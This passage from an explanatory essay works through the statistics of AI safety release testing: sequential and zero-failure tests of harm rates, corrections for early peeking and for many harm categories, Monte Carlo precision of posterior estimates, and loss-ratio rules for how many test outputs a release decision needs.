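That agrees fairly well with *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. It treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test: the evaluator must show that the model succeeds at the dangerous task less often than some threshold. The arithmetic is the same as for a harm rate. When the capability really is absent, the paper's sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials, with the same guarantees.

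Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability used too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. If a model fails all fifty attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 5.8%, even though fifty failures may look like convincing evidence that it can't do the task.

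A sequential test also needs more outputs to reliably pass models whose rates are close to the threshold. A model at 0.5% passes the test above only about 38% of the time, much as it does under the fixed plans. A tester who wants such models to pass has to design the test to distinguish 0.5% from 1%. A run with no harmful outputs then needs 585 outputs to pass, and Wald's approximation gives an average of about 1,700 for a model at 0.5%. That average is well below the fixed plan's 3,140, but any single test may run longer than the fixed plan, so a developer with a deadline usually needs to cap n. The cap changes the error rates, so the developer has to include it when calculating them.

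The method is older than computing, and engineers have long used it to test equipment. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center, explains it using devices that should survive 20 hours of use. The example allows looser error rates of 12.8% and aims to distinguish a survival rate of 90.5% from one of 81.9%. A batch can pass after 20 devices if none fails. Safety tests for AI models need far more samples because each harmless output provides so little evidence for one low harm rate over another.

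The value of stopping early depends on how much time and money it takes to produce and grade each output. A developer can generate thousands of responses in parallel and have another model grade them, so using a third fewer may save little. Stopping early saves more when experts grade the outputs or when an agent works for hours to produce each one.

### Looking at the results early

Testers often check results as they come in, even when they didn't plan a sequential test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the internal workings of AI models, describes experimenters looking at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and deciding each time whether to stop. An ordinary 95% interval isn't reliable under this practice, because its guarantee holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. Each look adds another chance of being misled by an unlucky run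 of results, so a tester who stops as soon as the results look favourable will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Suppose a tester starts with the first of the three plans in the earlier table, testing 299 outputs and intending to pass the model if none is harmful. One turns out to be harmful, so the tester extends the test to 473 outputs, where one harmful output is allowed. If a second appears, the tester extends it to 628, where two are allowed. Each plan has a false-pass rate of 5% by itself, but using them one after another passes a model with a 1% harmful-output rate about 9.3% of the time.

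Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. If testers choose the sample sizes or the pass rule after seeing results, or decide to let a model pass despite some successes at the dangerous task, they have to recalculate the error rate of the combined rule.

Starting over with new samples after each failure is worse. A developer that repeats the 299-output test until the model passes has about a 22% chance of approving a model with a 1% harmful-output rate within five tries. If the developer retrains the model between tries, the rate may really have fallen, but the new clean test still has to be judged alongside the earlier failures. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove a general version of this for an AI system that repeatedly revises its answer and has to decide when to release it. Suppose each check has some minimum chance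 of giving a misleading pass, whatever happened earlier. If the sum of these minimum chances grows without limit as checks continue, the system is certain to make a false release eventually.

One repair is to replace the interval with a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. The tester can then use the results so far to decide when to stop, and the current interval is still valid. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such intervals for the rate at which a model's answers to a given prompt break a rule. Sampling ends when the interval lies entirely above or entirely below the limit, and the model passes if it is below.

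*Certified Interventional Fidelity* builds its confidence sequence by dividing the total error probability, δ, among the checks. The check after output n may use 6δ/(π²n²) of it. The terms 1/n² add up to π²/6 over all n, so the checks together never use more than δ, however long the test continues. This method is easy to understand but needs a very large number of outputs when the harm rate is low. By the paper's formula, with δ at 5%, a tester would need about 139,000 clean outputs to bring the upper limit below 1%. The main reason is that the inequality behind the formula allows for the variance of a rate near 50%, which is about 25 times the variance of a rate near 1%.

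Wald's score leads to a method that needs far fewer outputs. Cho and Sun describe the general tool, an e-process, which behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against a hypothesis, here that the harm rate is at least 1%. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, no matter how often the tester checks the total.

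The likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1% satisfies this condition. Each harmless output multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each harmful one divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

At higher harm rates the average is below 1. A developer that passes the model when the money reaches 20 units therefore has a false-pass rate of at most 5%, even if it checks after every output and tests for as long as it likes.

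Reaching 20 units takes 332 clean outputs, only 33 more than the zero-failure test, and a model at 0.1% needs about 445 outputs on average. The extra outputs seem worthwhile because the developer can continue after early harmful outputs without invalidating the result. However, the developer has to choose the 0.1% in advance. With that choice, the money tends to shrink over time if the true rate is above about 0.39%, so a model at 0.5% may never pass even though it is below the threshold.

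Cho and Sun can't use a likelihood ratio in their setting because they don't know the probabilities behind the scores their system receives. Instead, they compare each new score with the high scores of earlier wrong answers and turn the comparison into a bet. In a coding case study, this method led to fewer premature releases of wrong programs than the simpler stopping rules they tried. A harm-rate test is easier, provided the outputs are independent and the grader labels each one harmful or harmless.

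### Testing many categories of harm

Developers usually test for more than one kind of harm. Anthropic's broad test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, and a developer might want a separate 1% threshold for each. With 299 outputs per area, the whole test would need 4,784 outputs.

Suppose a model is just above 1% in all 16 areas. It has a 5% chance of a clean result in each area, so the chance that the developer wrongly reports at least one area as safe is 56%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted error equally among the tests. Each area is allowed a 5%/16, or about 0.3%, chance of error and needs 574 clean outputs, for a total of 9,184. The chance of any false report is then at most 5%, whether or not results in different areas are related.

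Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide this correction, Bonferroni, for evaluations of several capabilities, along with a less strict one called Simes. Both use p-values. The p-value of a clean test is the chance that a model at the threshold would produce one (1.8% in the running example). Bonferroni compares every p-value with 5%/m, where m is the number of tests. Simes sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with twice that, and so on up to 5% for the last. In its basic form, Simes can only establish that at least one of the m capabilities is below its threshold, and it relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

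A release decision may not need either correction. If a model must pass in every category to be released, an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of release, however many categories there are, because it must pass in the category where it is unsafe. The correction matters for separate claims about each category, such as those in a system card, because readers may rely on any one of them.

Adding areas to this kind of release rule increases false holds. A model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1% in all 16 areas passes a single 299-output test 74% of the time, but it passes all 16 only 0.8% of the time. Applying a Bonferroni correction to the false-pass rate would lower its chances further. The developer instead needs a more forgiving plan in each area. Allowing up to four harmful outputs in 913 per area keeps the false-pass rate at 5% in each, and this model then passes all 16 about 96% of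 the time. The whole test takes about 14,600 outputs, three times as many as the version that allows no harmful outputs.

The tests so far presume that a model is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. Studies of harmful uplift, which measure how much an AI system helps people do dangerous things, usually presume that there is no uplift. A Bonferroni correction makes real dangers harder to detect in these studies, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections and reporting both the raw and corrected p-values. When a study finds no significant uplift, the paper recommends also testing whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set beforehand. Like the zero-failure rule, this further test puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety.

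## The precision of the evidence and the precision of the computation

In the running example, an exact formula gives the 1.8% probability that the harm rate exceeds 1 in 100. When a statistical model has no such formula, a computer can estimate the probability by sampling values of the harm rate, called posterior draws, from the posterior. The analysis then has two sample sizes, the number of test outputs and the number of posterior draws. The two are easy to confuse because people often call both "samples".

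Test outputs are evidence about the model. If the developer collects another 400 outputs and all are harmless, the probability falls from 1.8% to 0.03%. Taking a million draws from the original posterior would only calculate the 1.8% more precisely.

### The error in a posterior mean

The posterior standard deviation measures how uncertain the harm rate remains after the test. In the running example it is 0.248 percentage points, almost as large as the posterior mean of 0.249%. More draws give a better estimate of this standard deviation, but they don't make it smaller. Reducing it takes more test outputs or better prior information.

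The Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) is the error in a posterior summary that comes from using finitely many draws. For the mean it is

MCSE of the mean = posterior standard deviation / √ESS

Effective sample size (ESS) here means the number of independent posterior draws that would give the same precision as the actual draws. If the actual draws are already independent, ESS equals the number of draws.

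With an effective sample size of 100, the Monte Carlo standard error is a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, or 0.025 percentage points. The squares of the two errors add, so the total uncertainty about the harm rate is √(1 + 1/100) = 1.005 times the posterior standard deviation. Using only 100 independent draws therefore widens the uncertainty by 0.5%, which is the most that further draws could remove. *Section 4. Monte Carlo* (2021), a reader's notes on the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives the same factor and concludes that 100 independent draws are enough for most examples.

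Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, tried even fewer draws when estimating how long pupils took to recover from influenza in an outbreak at a British boarding school. A run with 4,000 draws gave a median of 1.85 days and a 90% interval from 1.61 to 2.12. A run with 40 draws gave 1.79 days and an interval from 1.45 to 2.18. They judged the 40-draw estimate just as useful medically, since staff only needed to know that symptoms would probably last about two days. To predict a patient's recovery more precisely, they would have needed more data and a better model.

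A small MCSE can also make weak evidence look strong. *Markov chain Monte Carlo standard errors* (2007), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, criticises an analysis that reported a posterior mean of 23.23 with an MCSE of 0.04 but left out the posterior standard deviation. A developer who drew 10,000 values in the running example would make the same mistake by reporting a harm rate of 0.249% ± 0.0025%, even though the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.006% to 0.92%.

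### Draws needed for a release decision

A release decision usually depends on q, the probability that the harm rate exceeds the threshold. The computer estimates q as the share of posterior draws above the threshold. Each draw is either above it or not, so the error has the same form as the standard error of an observed harm rate:

MCSE of q = √(q(1 − q)/ESS)

The table applies these formulas to the running example. It also includes the 95% upper bound, whose error depends on the posterior density near the bound.

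| Summary of the posterior | Exact value | MCSE, ESS of 100 | MCSE, ESS of 1,000 | MCSE, ESS of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | 0.249% | 0.025 points | 0.008 points | 0.004 points |
| 95% upper bound | 0.744% | 0.11 points | 0.034 points | 0.017 points |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 100 | 1.8% | 1.3 points | 0.42 points | 0.21 points |

With an effective sample size (ESS) of 100, the error in the mean is a tenth of the mean, but the error in q is about three-quarters of q. Whether the error in q is small enough depends on the cut-off for q.

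Suppose the developer releases the model if q is below 5%. The true q is 3.2 percentage points below this cut-off, which is two standard errors when the ESS is about 70. With 70 independent draws, the estimate would be above 5% only about 4% of the time. If the developer instead requires q to be below 1%, the same q is 0.8 points too high, and the ESS must be about 1,150 for that gap to equal two standard errors. The stricter rule therefore takes about 16 times as many draws, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

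Some decisions need very few draws. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the 400 clean outputs give a q of 67%, far above both cut-offs. The chance that ten independent draws would all fall below that threshold is about 1 in 64,000.

The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between q and the cut-off. If q were 1.1% and the cut-off 1%, the developer would need an ESS of about 43,500 to put two standard errors between them. Even with unlimited computing time, the result would be of doubtful value, because other choices affect q far more. In the running example, the Jeffreys prior gives a q of about 0.5%, on the other side of the 1% cut-off. More draws can't show which prior is better, but the choice becomes unimportant with enough test outputs, since q is well below 1% with either prior after 800 clean outputs.

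When q is small, zero counts are a problem here too. With 100 independent draws, there is a 17% chance that none exceeds 1 in 100, in which case the estimate of q and its estimated MCSE are both zero. *BDA lecture 4*, from a course by the statistician Aki Vehtari, instead uses a beta distribution for the uncertainty in q, much as a tester would for a clean safety test. If none of the 100 draws exceeds 1 in 100, the 95% upper bound on q is about 3%, which is low enough for a 5% cut-off but not for a 1% cut-off.

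The lecture also advises taking many more than 1/q draws, where 1/q is 56 in the running example. When q is near 5%, 100 draws give an estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and 2,000 draws give one accurate to within about 1.

### Correlated draws

Complicated models usually need Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method in which the computer produces each new draw by taking a random step from the last one. The resulting series is called a chain. Neighbouring draws tend to be similar, so each adds less information than an independent draw would. For S draws from one chain,

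ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation is 0.5 at one step and halves with each further step, the terms in the inner brackets add up to 1, and ESS is a third of S. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step and shrinks by a tenth with each further step, they add up to 9, so 4,000 draws are worth only about 210 independent ones. In the influenza example, 4,000 draws were worth between about 2,450 and 2,820, and 40 draws were worth about 20.

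Correlations can also be negative, in which case the errors partly cancel and ESS can exceed the number of draws. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) report in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that this is likely when Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, samples from a posterior that is close to a bell curve. But the gain rarely extends to both the mean and the tails.

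The same chain therefore has a different ESS for each summary of the posterior. The mean depends on every value in the chain, while q depends only on whether each value is above the threshold. A chain may move quickly around the middle of the posterior but enter the upper tail rarely and stay there for many steps. Ten consecutive draws above the threshold may then provide little more information about q than one draw.

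Vehtari and colleagues separate bulk ESS, which measures precision near the centre of the distribution, from tail ESS, the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. They consider tail ESS especially important when a decision depends on whether a quantile is above or below a fixed value, as when a developer compares an upper bound with a release threshold.

In the running example, the threshold of 1 in 100 is at the 98.2% point of the posterior, so even tail ESS, which uses the 95% quantile, doesn't cover it. If the developer were using MCMC, they would do better to record a 1 for each draw above the threshold and a 0 for each draw below it, calculate the ESS of that series, and use the result in the formula for q.

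A small probability can be poorly estimated even when the effective sample size (ESS) is high. *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* (Vehtari, 2020, updated March 2026) estimates a 0.5% probability that summer temperatures in northern Finland are rising by more than 4 degrees a century. The ESS for this estimate is about 3,400, but the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) is 0.12 percentage points, about a quarter of the estimate.

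Statisticians also calculate effective sample sizes for clustered test outputs and for samples with unequal weights. A safety report that gives "an effective sample size of 4,000" should specify whether the figure refers to test outputs or posterior draws, because an analysis of 400 outputs can produce 4,000 effective posterior draws.

### When simulation is necessary

The running example needs no posterior draws. Separate tests for 16 policy areas don't need them either if the developer gives each area its own independent beta prior. The probability that all 16 rates are below their thresholds is then the product of the 16 separate probabilities.

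The posterior for the overall harm rate, which weights each area by its share of traffic, has no equally simple formula. But a computer can approximate it by repeatedly drawing a value from each of the 16 posteriors and taking the weighted average. These draws are independent, so there is no Markov chain to check for convergence.

Hariri and colleagues also avoid simulation, by giving exact formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation of a model's average score over many questions, including questions with partial credit. Their method gives each question its own prior, uniform by default. This works well for ranking models on mathematics benchmarks, where it produces the same ranking as the average score.

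For rare harms, however, giving each prompt a separate uniform prior produces estimates that are far too high. Suppose a developer sends 400 different prompts once each and every response is harmless. The posterior for each prompt is Beta(1, 2), which has a mean of one-third, so the estimated average harm rate is 33%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. The calculation is exact, but the uniform prior sets each prompt's expected harm rate at one-half, and a single harmless response lowers it only to one-third.

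A hierarchical model avoids this by using the results from all the prompts to estimate how much their harm rates vary. For example, it can represent each prompt's rate as an overall level plus one adjustment for the category and another for the prompt, and estimate the typical size of these adjustments. A clean result on one prompt then lowers the estimated rates for the others.

Such a model has more than 400 unknowns for 400 prompts, and its posterior usually has no formula. Calculating the posterior on a grid isn't practical either. *BDA lecture 4* estimates that a laptop checking 50 million points a second would take 60 years to cover ten unknowns at 50 values each. MCMC is feasible because it draws most of its samples where the posterior probability is concentrated.

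Hierarchical models can still be hard to sample. The less the prompts differ, the more tightly their adjustments must cluster around zero. Vehtari and colleagues describe the resulting posterior as funnel-shaped, and sampling steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too large for the narrow part. Safety tests seem likely to have this problem, because a test with few harmful outputs provides little information about how much the prompts differ.

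A chain that misses part of the posterior can give the wrong q, and running it longer may not help. Margossian and Gelman note that computational problems often come from the statistical model itself. They suggest checking the code for errors, rewriting the model in an equivalent form that is easier to sample, or adding prior information.

### How many draws to take

Published advice on the number of draws ranges from about a dozen to more than 200,000, mainly because the advisers use the draws for different purposes. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which argues that people can decide well from very few samples, cites a 2004 textbook by Gelman and co-authors. According to the textbook, 100 draws are often enough, but 2,500 or more are advisable when rare events matter, since a smaller sample may contain none of them. In the running example, 2,500 independent draws would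 include about 44 above the threshold, and the MCSE of q would be about 0.26 percentage points.

Vul and colleagues also cite a textbook by Gamerman and Lopes that puts the number of draws needed for a sufficiently precise 95% interval at 600, or even 3,746. The ends of an interval are in the tails, where draws are sparse. *Inference from simulations* (2008), another post on Gelman's blog, shows five intervals for a standard bell curve, each estimated from 100 independent draws. The correct upper limit is 1.96, but the five estimates ranged from 1.69 to 2.38.

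Another way to handle rare events is to fit a simple distribution to the draws and calculate the tail probability from it. *Section 4. Monte Carlo* describes this method with a bell curve. The method can give badly wrong answers for harm rates. In the running example, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior gives a q of 0.12%, about 14 times too low, because the posterior has a much longer upper tail.

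The largest required effective sample sizes (ESS) come from rules that demand a very precise posterior mean. In an example with ten regression coefficients, *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives a required ESS of 55,191 at one tolerance and 220,766 at half that tolerance. Margossian and Gelman accept that long runs can make sense in statistical physics, where the goal is the average itself. A developer rarely needs to compute the posterior mean of the harm rate that precisely, because the test outputs leave so much uncertainty about the rate.

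Checking that the chains have converged can take more draws than making the decision. Stan's *Posterior Analysis* says that convergence is guaranteed only as the number of draws grows without limit, so users have to test for it. The usual check, R-hat, compares the spread of the draws pooled from all the chains to the spread within each chain. It should be close to 1, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the draws only if it is below 1.01. In five runs of the influenza example with 40 draws each, R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, even though the chains had nearly converged.

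Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and a total ESS above 400, or about 50 for each half of each chain, to make R-hat reliable. Margossian and Gelman give a lower minimum of 100. A developer that needs an ESS of only 70 to compare q with a 5% cut-off should still aim for 400, because otherwise it will have little reason to trust the estimate.

To estimate the mean of a posterior close to a bell curve, Vehtari suggests roughly 100 independent draws for one significant digit and 2,000 for two. Stan's default of four chains with 1,000 draws each often gives an ESS above 2,000. If the ESS for q is also that high, the default is enough for either cut-off in the running example. A contributor to *How much is enough (neff)*, a thread on a Stan users' forum, advises more care with the digits when a decision depends on a threshold.

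Long runs are best left until the model is nearly final. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) compares running many iterations of a newly written model to premature optimisation in software, because a few iterations are often enough to reveal coding errors.

Once the computation is working, more evidence may help more than more draws. In the temperature analysis, the probability that summers are warming was about 99.3%, with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Vehtari calculates that estimating the third digit accurately would take 64 times as many iterations, and suggests considering more temperature data instead.

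## Whether a yes-or-no decision needs fewer samples

In the running example, the release decision was clear even though the harm rate remained uncertain. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes the same point about doctors choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. In the simplest cases, the better choice depends only on whether the probability of illness is above or below a threshold.

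Studies designed around a decision can be much smaller than studies designed around conventional error rates. MSLT-II, a trial of surgery for melanoma, enrolled 1,939 patients, but according to Manski, 488 would have been enough for a near-optimal choice of treatment.

### The case for one sample

Vul and colleagues go much further and argue that people often do best to decide after one sample, or a few. In their model, a person chooses between two actions, one of which is correct. Let c be the probability, given everything the person knows, that the better-supported action is correct, so c is at least one-half. The person can't calculate c but can imagine possible states of the world, each drawn from the posterior, and then take the action that is correct in most of them. With an odd number of draws, d, the probability that the majority favours the better-supported action is

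Q = the sum, over every j above d/2, of C(d, j) × cʲ × (1 − c)ᵈ⁻ʲ

The person then makes the correct choice with probability Qc + (1 − Q)(1 − c). The second term is included because the less-supported action is sometimes correct.

If c is 70%, the person chooses correctly 58% of the time with one draw, 61% with three and 70% with unlimited draws. Vul and colleagues also average over all values of c, treating each as equally likely. Their formula then gives an accuracy of 50% with no draws, 66.7% with one, 70% with three and 75% with unlimited draws, so the first draw provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

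Each draw also takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. If a correct choice earns one point and a mistake loses one, a single draw is best whenever the action takes less than ten times as long as a draw. If mistakes lose no points and a draw takes as long as the action, the person should guess, because two guesses earn at least as much as one careful choice. Quicker draws justify taking more of them. Letting the person stop early when the draws agree hardly changes the average number needed.

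### Why the argument doesn't transfer to release tests

The samples in this decision model are drawn from a posterior and add no evidence, whereas a release test collects new observations. Vul and colleagues make the same distinction, but they expect similar trade-offs when people gather evidence from the world, which is reasonable because drawing samples and gathering evidence both take time. However, their recommended number of samples doesn't carry over to a release test, because a single harmless response is almost as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one.

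The losses are also different. The model covers penalties for a mistake from zero up to the size of the reward for a correct choice. A penalty twice the reward falls outside that range, because the person may then do better to avoid choosing. In the running example, 400 clean outputs leave a 1.8% probability that the harm rate exceeds 1 in 100. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false hold, the expected loss is 1.78 for releasing the model and 0.98 for holding it, so the developer should hold it. But there is an 84% chance that none of ten posterior draws exceeds the threshold, and a developer relying on those draws alone would then release the model. Vul and colleagues illustrate this problem with Russian roulette, where a few draws may never include the loaded chamber. They suggest drawing high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability alone would justify.

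Finally, the advice maximises the reward per unit of time over a long series of choices, but a developer releases few major models and can't make up for a serious false pass by quickly approving several safe ones. Vul and colleagues found that even in laboratory experiments, people behaved as though they used more draws when a good decision was worth more (a correlation of 0.61 across 25 published experiments).

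*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) offers a separate argument for small samples of real observations, based on how companies should test new product ideas. If most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, a company does better to run many small tests than a few large ones. A small test is enough to detect a huge success, and the company loses little by overlooking a mediocre idea. In safety testing, the rare, very large outcomes are losses, so this argument doesn't support releasing a model after a small test.

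### The loss-ratio rule

To find out how much evidence a release needs, set the cost of a false hold at 1 and the cost of a false pass at L, the loss ratio. Releasing a model has an expected loss of L times the probability that it is unsafe. Holding it has an expected loss equal to the probability that it is safe. The developer should release the model if

L × P(unsafe) ≤ P(safe)

Dividing both sides by L × P(safe) gives the rule that Kaur uses, which is to release the model if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. As a probability, the limit is 1/(1 + L), which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 9.1% if L is 10 and just under 1% if L is 100. In the running example, the odds that the model is unsafe are about 1 to 55 after 400 clean outputs, so the developer should release it if L is 55 or less. If L is 100, the developer would need 59 more clean outputs.

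The test affects the decision through the likelihood ratio, which is here the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. For the developer to release the model, the ratio can be at most

1/(L × prior odds)

This limit depends on the developer's losses and beliefs, unlike a fixed 5% chance of a false pass. Manski objects that hypothesis testing does not justify its conventional error rates and ignores how much loss each error causes. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of power calculations, which set the sample size to control error probabilities without accounting for the consequences of the later decision.

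### What a test is worth

The value of sample information is how much a test of a given size is expected to reduce decision loss, before subtracting the test's cost. It cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which is what the developer would expect to gain from learning the true harmful-output rate. *Value of Information* (2017) traces the value of perfect information to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

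Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1%, which is unsafe, or 0.1%, which is safe, and the developer considers the two equally likely. If releasing an unsafe model and holding a safe one each carry a loss of 1, then without a test, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. Perfect information would reduce this to zero, so it is worth 0.5.

Now the developer tests 100 outputs. If all are harmless, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.999)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.40, so the odds favour the safe rate and the developer releases the model. One harmful output raises the ratio to about 4.1, and the developer holds the model. The expected loss is then

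0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.5 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) = 0.183 + 0.048 = 0.231

The first term comes from unsafe models that pass and the second from safe models that fail. The test removes about 54% of the original loss of 0.5, even though 100 outputs would be far too few to estimate either rate. A small test can therefore work well when the two errors are equally bad.

With L at 100, the same test is worth nothing. The developer would hold the model without testing, at an expected loss of 0.5. After 100 clean outputs, the odds that it is unsafe have fallen from even to 0.40, but they need to reach 0.01. The developer holds the model whatever the test finds, so the money spent on the test is wasted. The smallest test that could change the decision satisfies

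(0.99/0.999)ⁿ ≤ 1/100

which gives n ≥ 4.605/0.00905, or 509 outputs. At that size the test is still nearly worthless, because a clean result only just justifies release. It reduces the expected loss by 0.0004.

With 1,000 outputs, the developer can release the model after one harmful output but not after two. The likelihood ratio is about 0.0012 in the first case and 0.012 in the second. A model with a 1% harm rate passes with probability 0.00048, and a model with a 0.1% rate fails with probability 0.264. The expected loss is

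0.5 × 100 × 0.00048 + 0.5 × 0.264 = 0.024 + 0.132 = 0.156

The test cuts the loss from 0.50 to about 0.16. Most of the remaining loss comes from false holds, because the developer demands such strong evidence before release. The table shows what share of the original loss is removed by tests of different sizes, each with the best pass mark for that loss ratio.

| Test outputs | Loss removed, L = 1 | Loss removed, L = 10 | Loss removed, L = 100 |
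|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 77% | 25% | 0% |
| 500 | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 89% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.7% |

The standard zero-failure test for a 1% threshold, which uses 299 outputs, would be useful to a developer with a loss ratio of 1 or 10, but it has no value for one with a ratio of 100 and even prior odds.

The developer chooses the n that gives the largest difference between the test's value and its cost. Suppose a false hold costs $1 million and a false pass $100 million. If each output costs $10 to generate and grade, the best fixed-size test has about 2,400 outputs, and at $100 each it has about 1,400. Above roughly $360 per output, no test of any size is worth its cost, and the developer should hold the model without testing it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) likewise recommends weighing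 an evaluation's informational value against its burden, and measures the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity.

The best sample size for product tests is similarly sensitive to cost. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm that can try a new idea in up to 1,000 business units, such as shops. The firm expects the idea to lower revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If testing all 1,000 units would cost 0.1% of revenue, the firm should test about 430. At a cost of 1% it should test 110, and at 5% it shouldn't test any. A standard power calculation gives about 890 units in every case, because it leaves out the cost of testing and the firm's prior. With other numbers, the power calculation could give too few units.

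### Why the first outputs may be worthless

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information, unlike most goods, can have increasing returns, so the first few units can be worth less than later ones. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why. Each action is best over a range of beliefs, so evidence that leaves the decision maker within the same range can't improve the choice. With L at 100, the developer holds the model whenever the probability that it is unsafe is above about 1%. If that probability starts at 50%, 300 clean outputs lower it to 6.2%, and the developer still holds the model.

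In this example, the value of sampling stays flat up to 508 outputs, then rises steeply and levels off as the sample grows. Economists call this a non-concavity. Chade and Schlee (2001) note in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that it leads people to buy either a substantial amount of information or none. In one of their examples, the value of information is convex at every sample size, so its returns never diminish.

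The flat part of the curve can mislead a developer who tests in batches. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a rule that stops a trial when the value of information from the next group of patients falls below its cost. If the developer with L at 100 applied this rule to batches of 100 outputs, it would stop before the first batch, even though 1,000 outputs would remove more than two-thirds of the expected loss. To avoid this mistake, the developer has to consider the value of several batches together.

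The first outputs aren't always worthless. Chade and Schlee show that the result depends on two main conditions. The decision maker must start with one clearly best action, and a small amount of information must not change beliefs very much. The first condition fails in the equal-loss example because the developer starts out indifferent between releasing and holding, so a single output reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.4955.

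The second condition fails when a harmful output could reverse a decision to release. Suppose L is still 100, but the developer starts with only a 0.5% probability that the model is unsafe, perhaps because it is a minor update to a well-tested one. Without a test, the developer should release it, with an expected loss of 0.5. A harmful output is ten times as likely at the unsafe rate as at the safe rate, so testing even one output could change the decision. A test of 100 outputs removes about 44% of the expected loss, although the same test is worthless when the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe.

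A small test is therefore much better at stopping a release the developer would otherwise make than at justifying one it would otherwise refuse. A few hundred outputs can be a sensible final check on a model the developer already has good reason to trust, but they can't replace those reasons if wrongly releasing the model would be much worse than wrongly withholding it.

Whitmeyer also gives a counterargument to the non-concavity. If information is measured by how far it moves beliefs on average, and the decision maker can choose the most useful evidence of a given amount, the first unit of information always has positive value. A developer that samples more outputs from the same set of prompts can't choose its evidence this way, but it may be able to find a more revealing test. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against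 a safe one 10% of the time. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Three independent failures would reduce even odds to 1 to 729, which is stronger evidence than the 509 clean outputs in the example above.

The campaign needs so few repetitions because its success rates against safe and unsafe models are far apart. A campaign that succeeded 90% of the time against both would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe. To know that the rates differ, testers would have to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it succeeds against safe models. Kaur considers the rate for safe models harder to estimate.

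### How the answer moves

The smallest test in which a clean result can justify release is

n ≥ ln(L × prior odds) / ln((1 − safe rate)/(1 − unsafe rate))

where the prior odds are the odds that the model is unsafe. If L × prior odds is 1 or less, the developer would release the model without a test, and the formula doesn't apply. The table changes one input at a time from the example with an unsafe rate of 1%, a safe rate of 0.1%, even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100.

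| Change from the example | Clean outputs needed to justify release |
|---|---|
| None | 509 |
| Loss ratio of 10 | 255 |
| Loss ratio of 1,000 | 764 |
| Prior probability of 10% that the model is unsafe | 267 |
| Prior probability of 90% that the model is unsafe | 752 |
| Safe rate of 0.01% | 463 |
| Safe rate of 0.5% | 915 |
| Safe rate of 0.8% | 2,282 |

The number of clean outputs required depends on the logarithms of the loss ratio and the prior odds, so large changes in either have moderate effects. Making the loss ratio ten times higher adds about 254 clean outputs, whatever the starting ratio. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a false pass would be may still agree that 1,000 clean outputs are enough.

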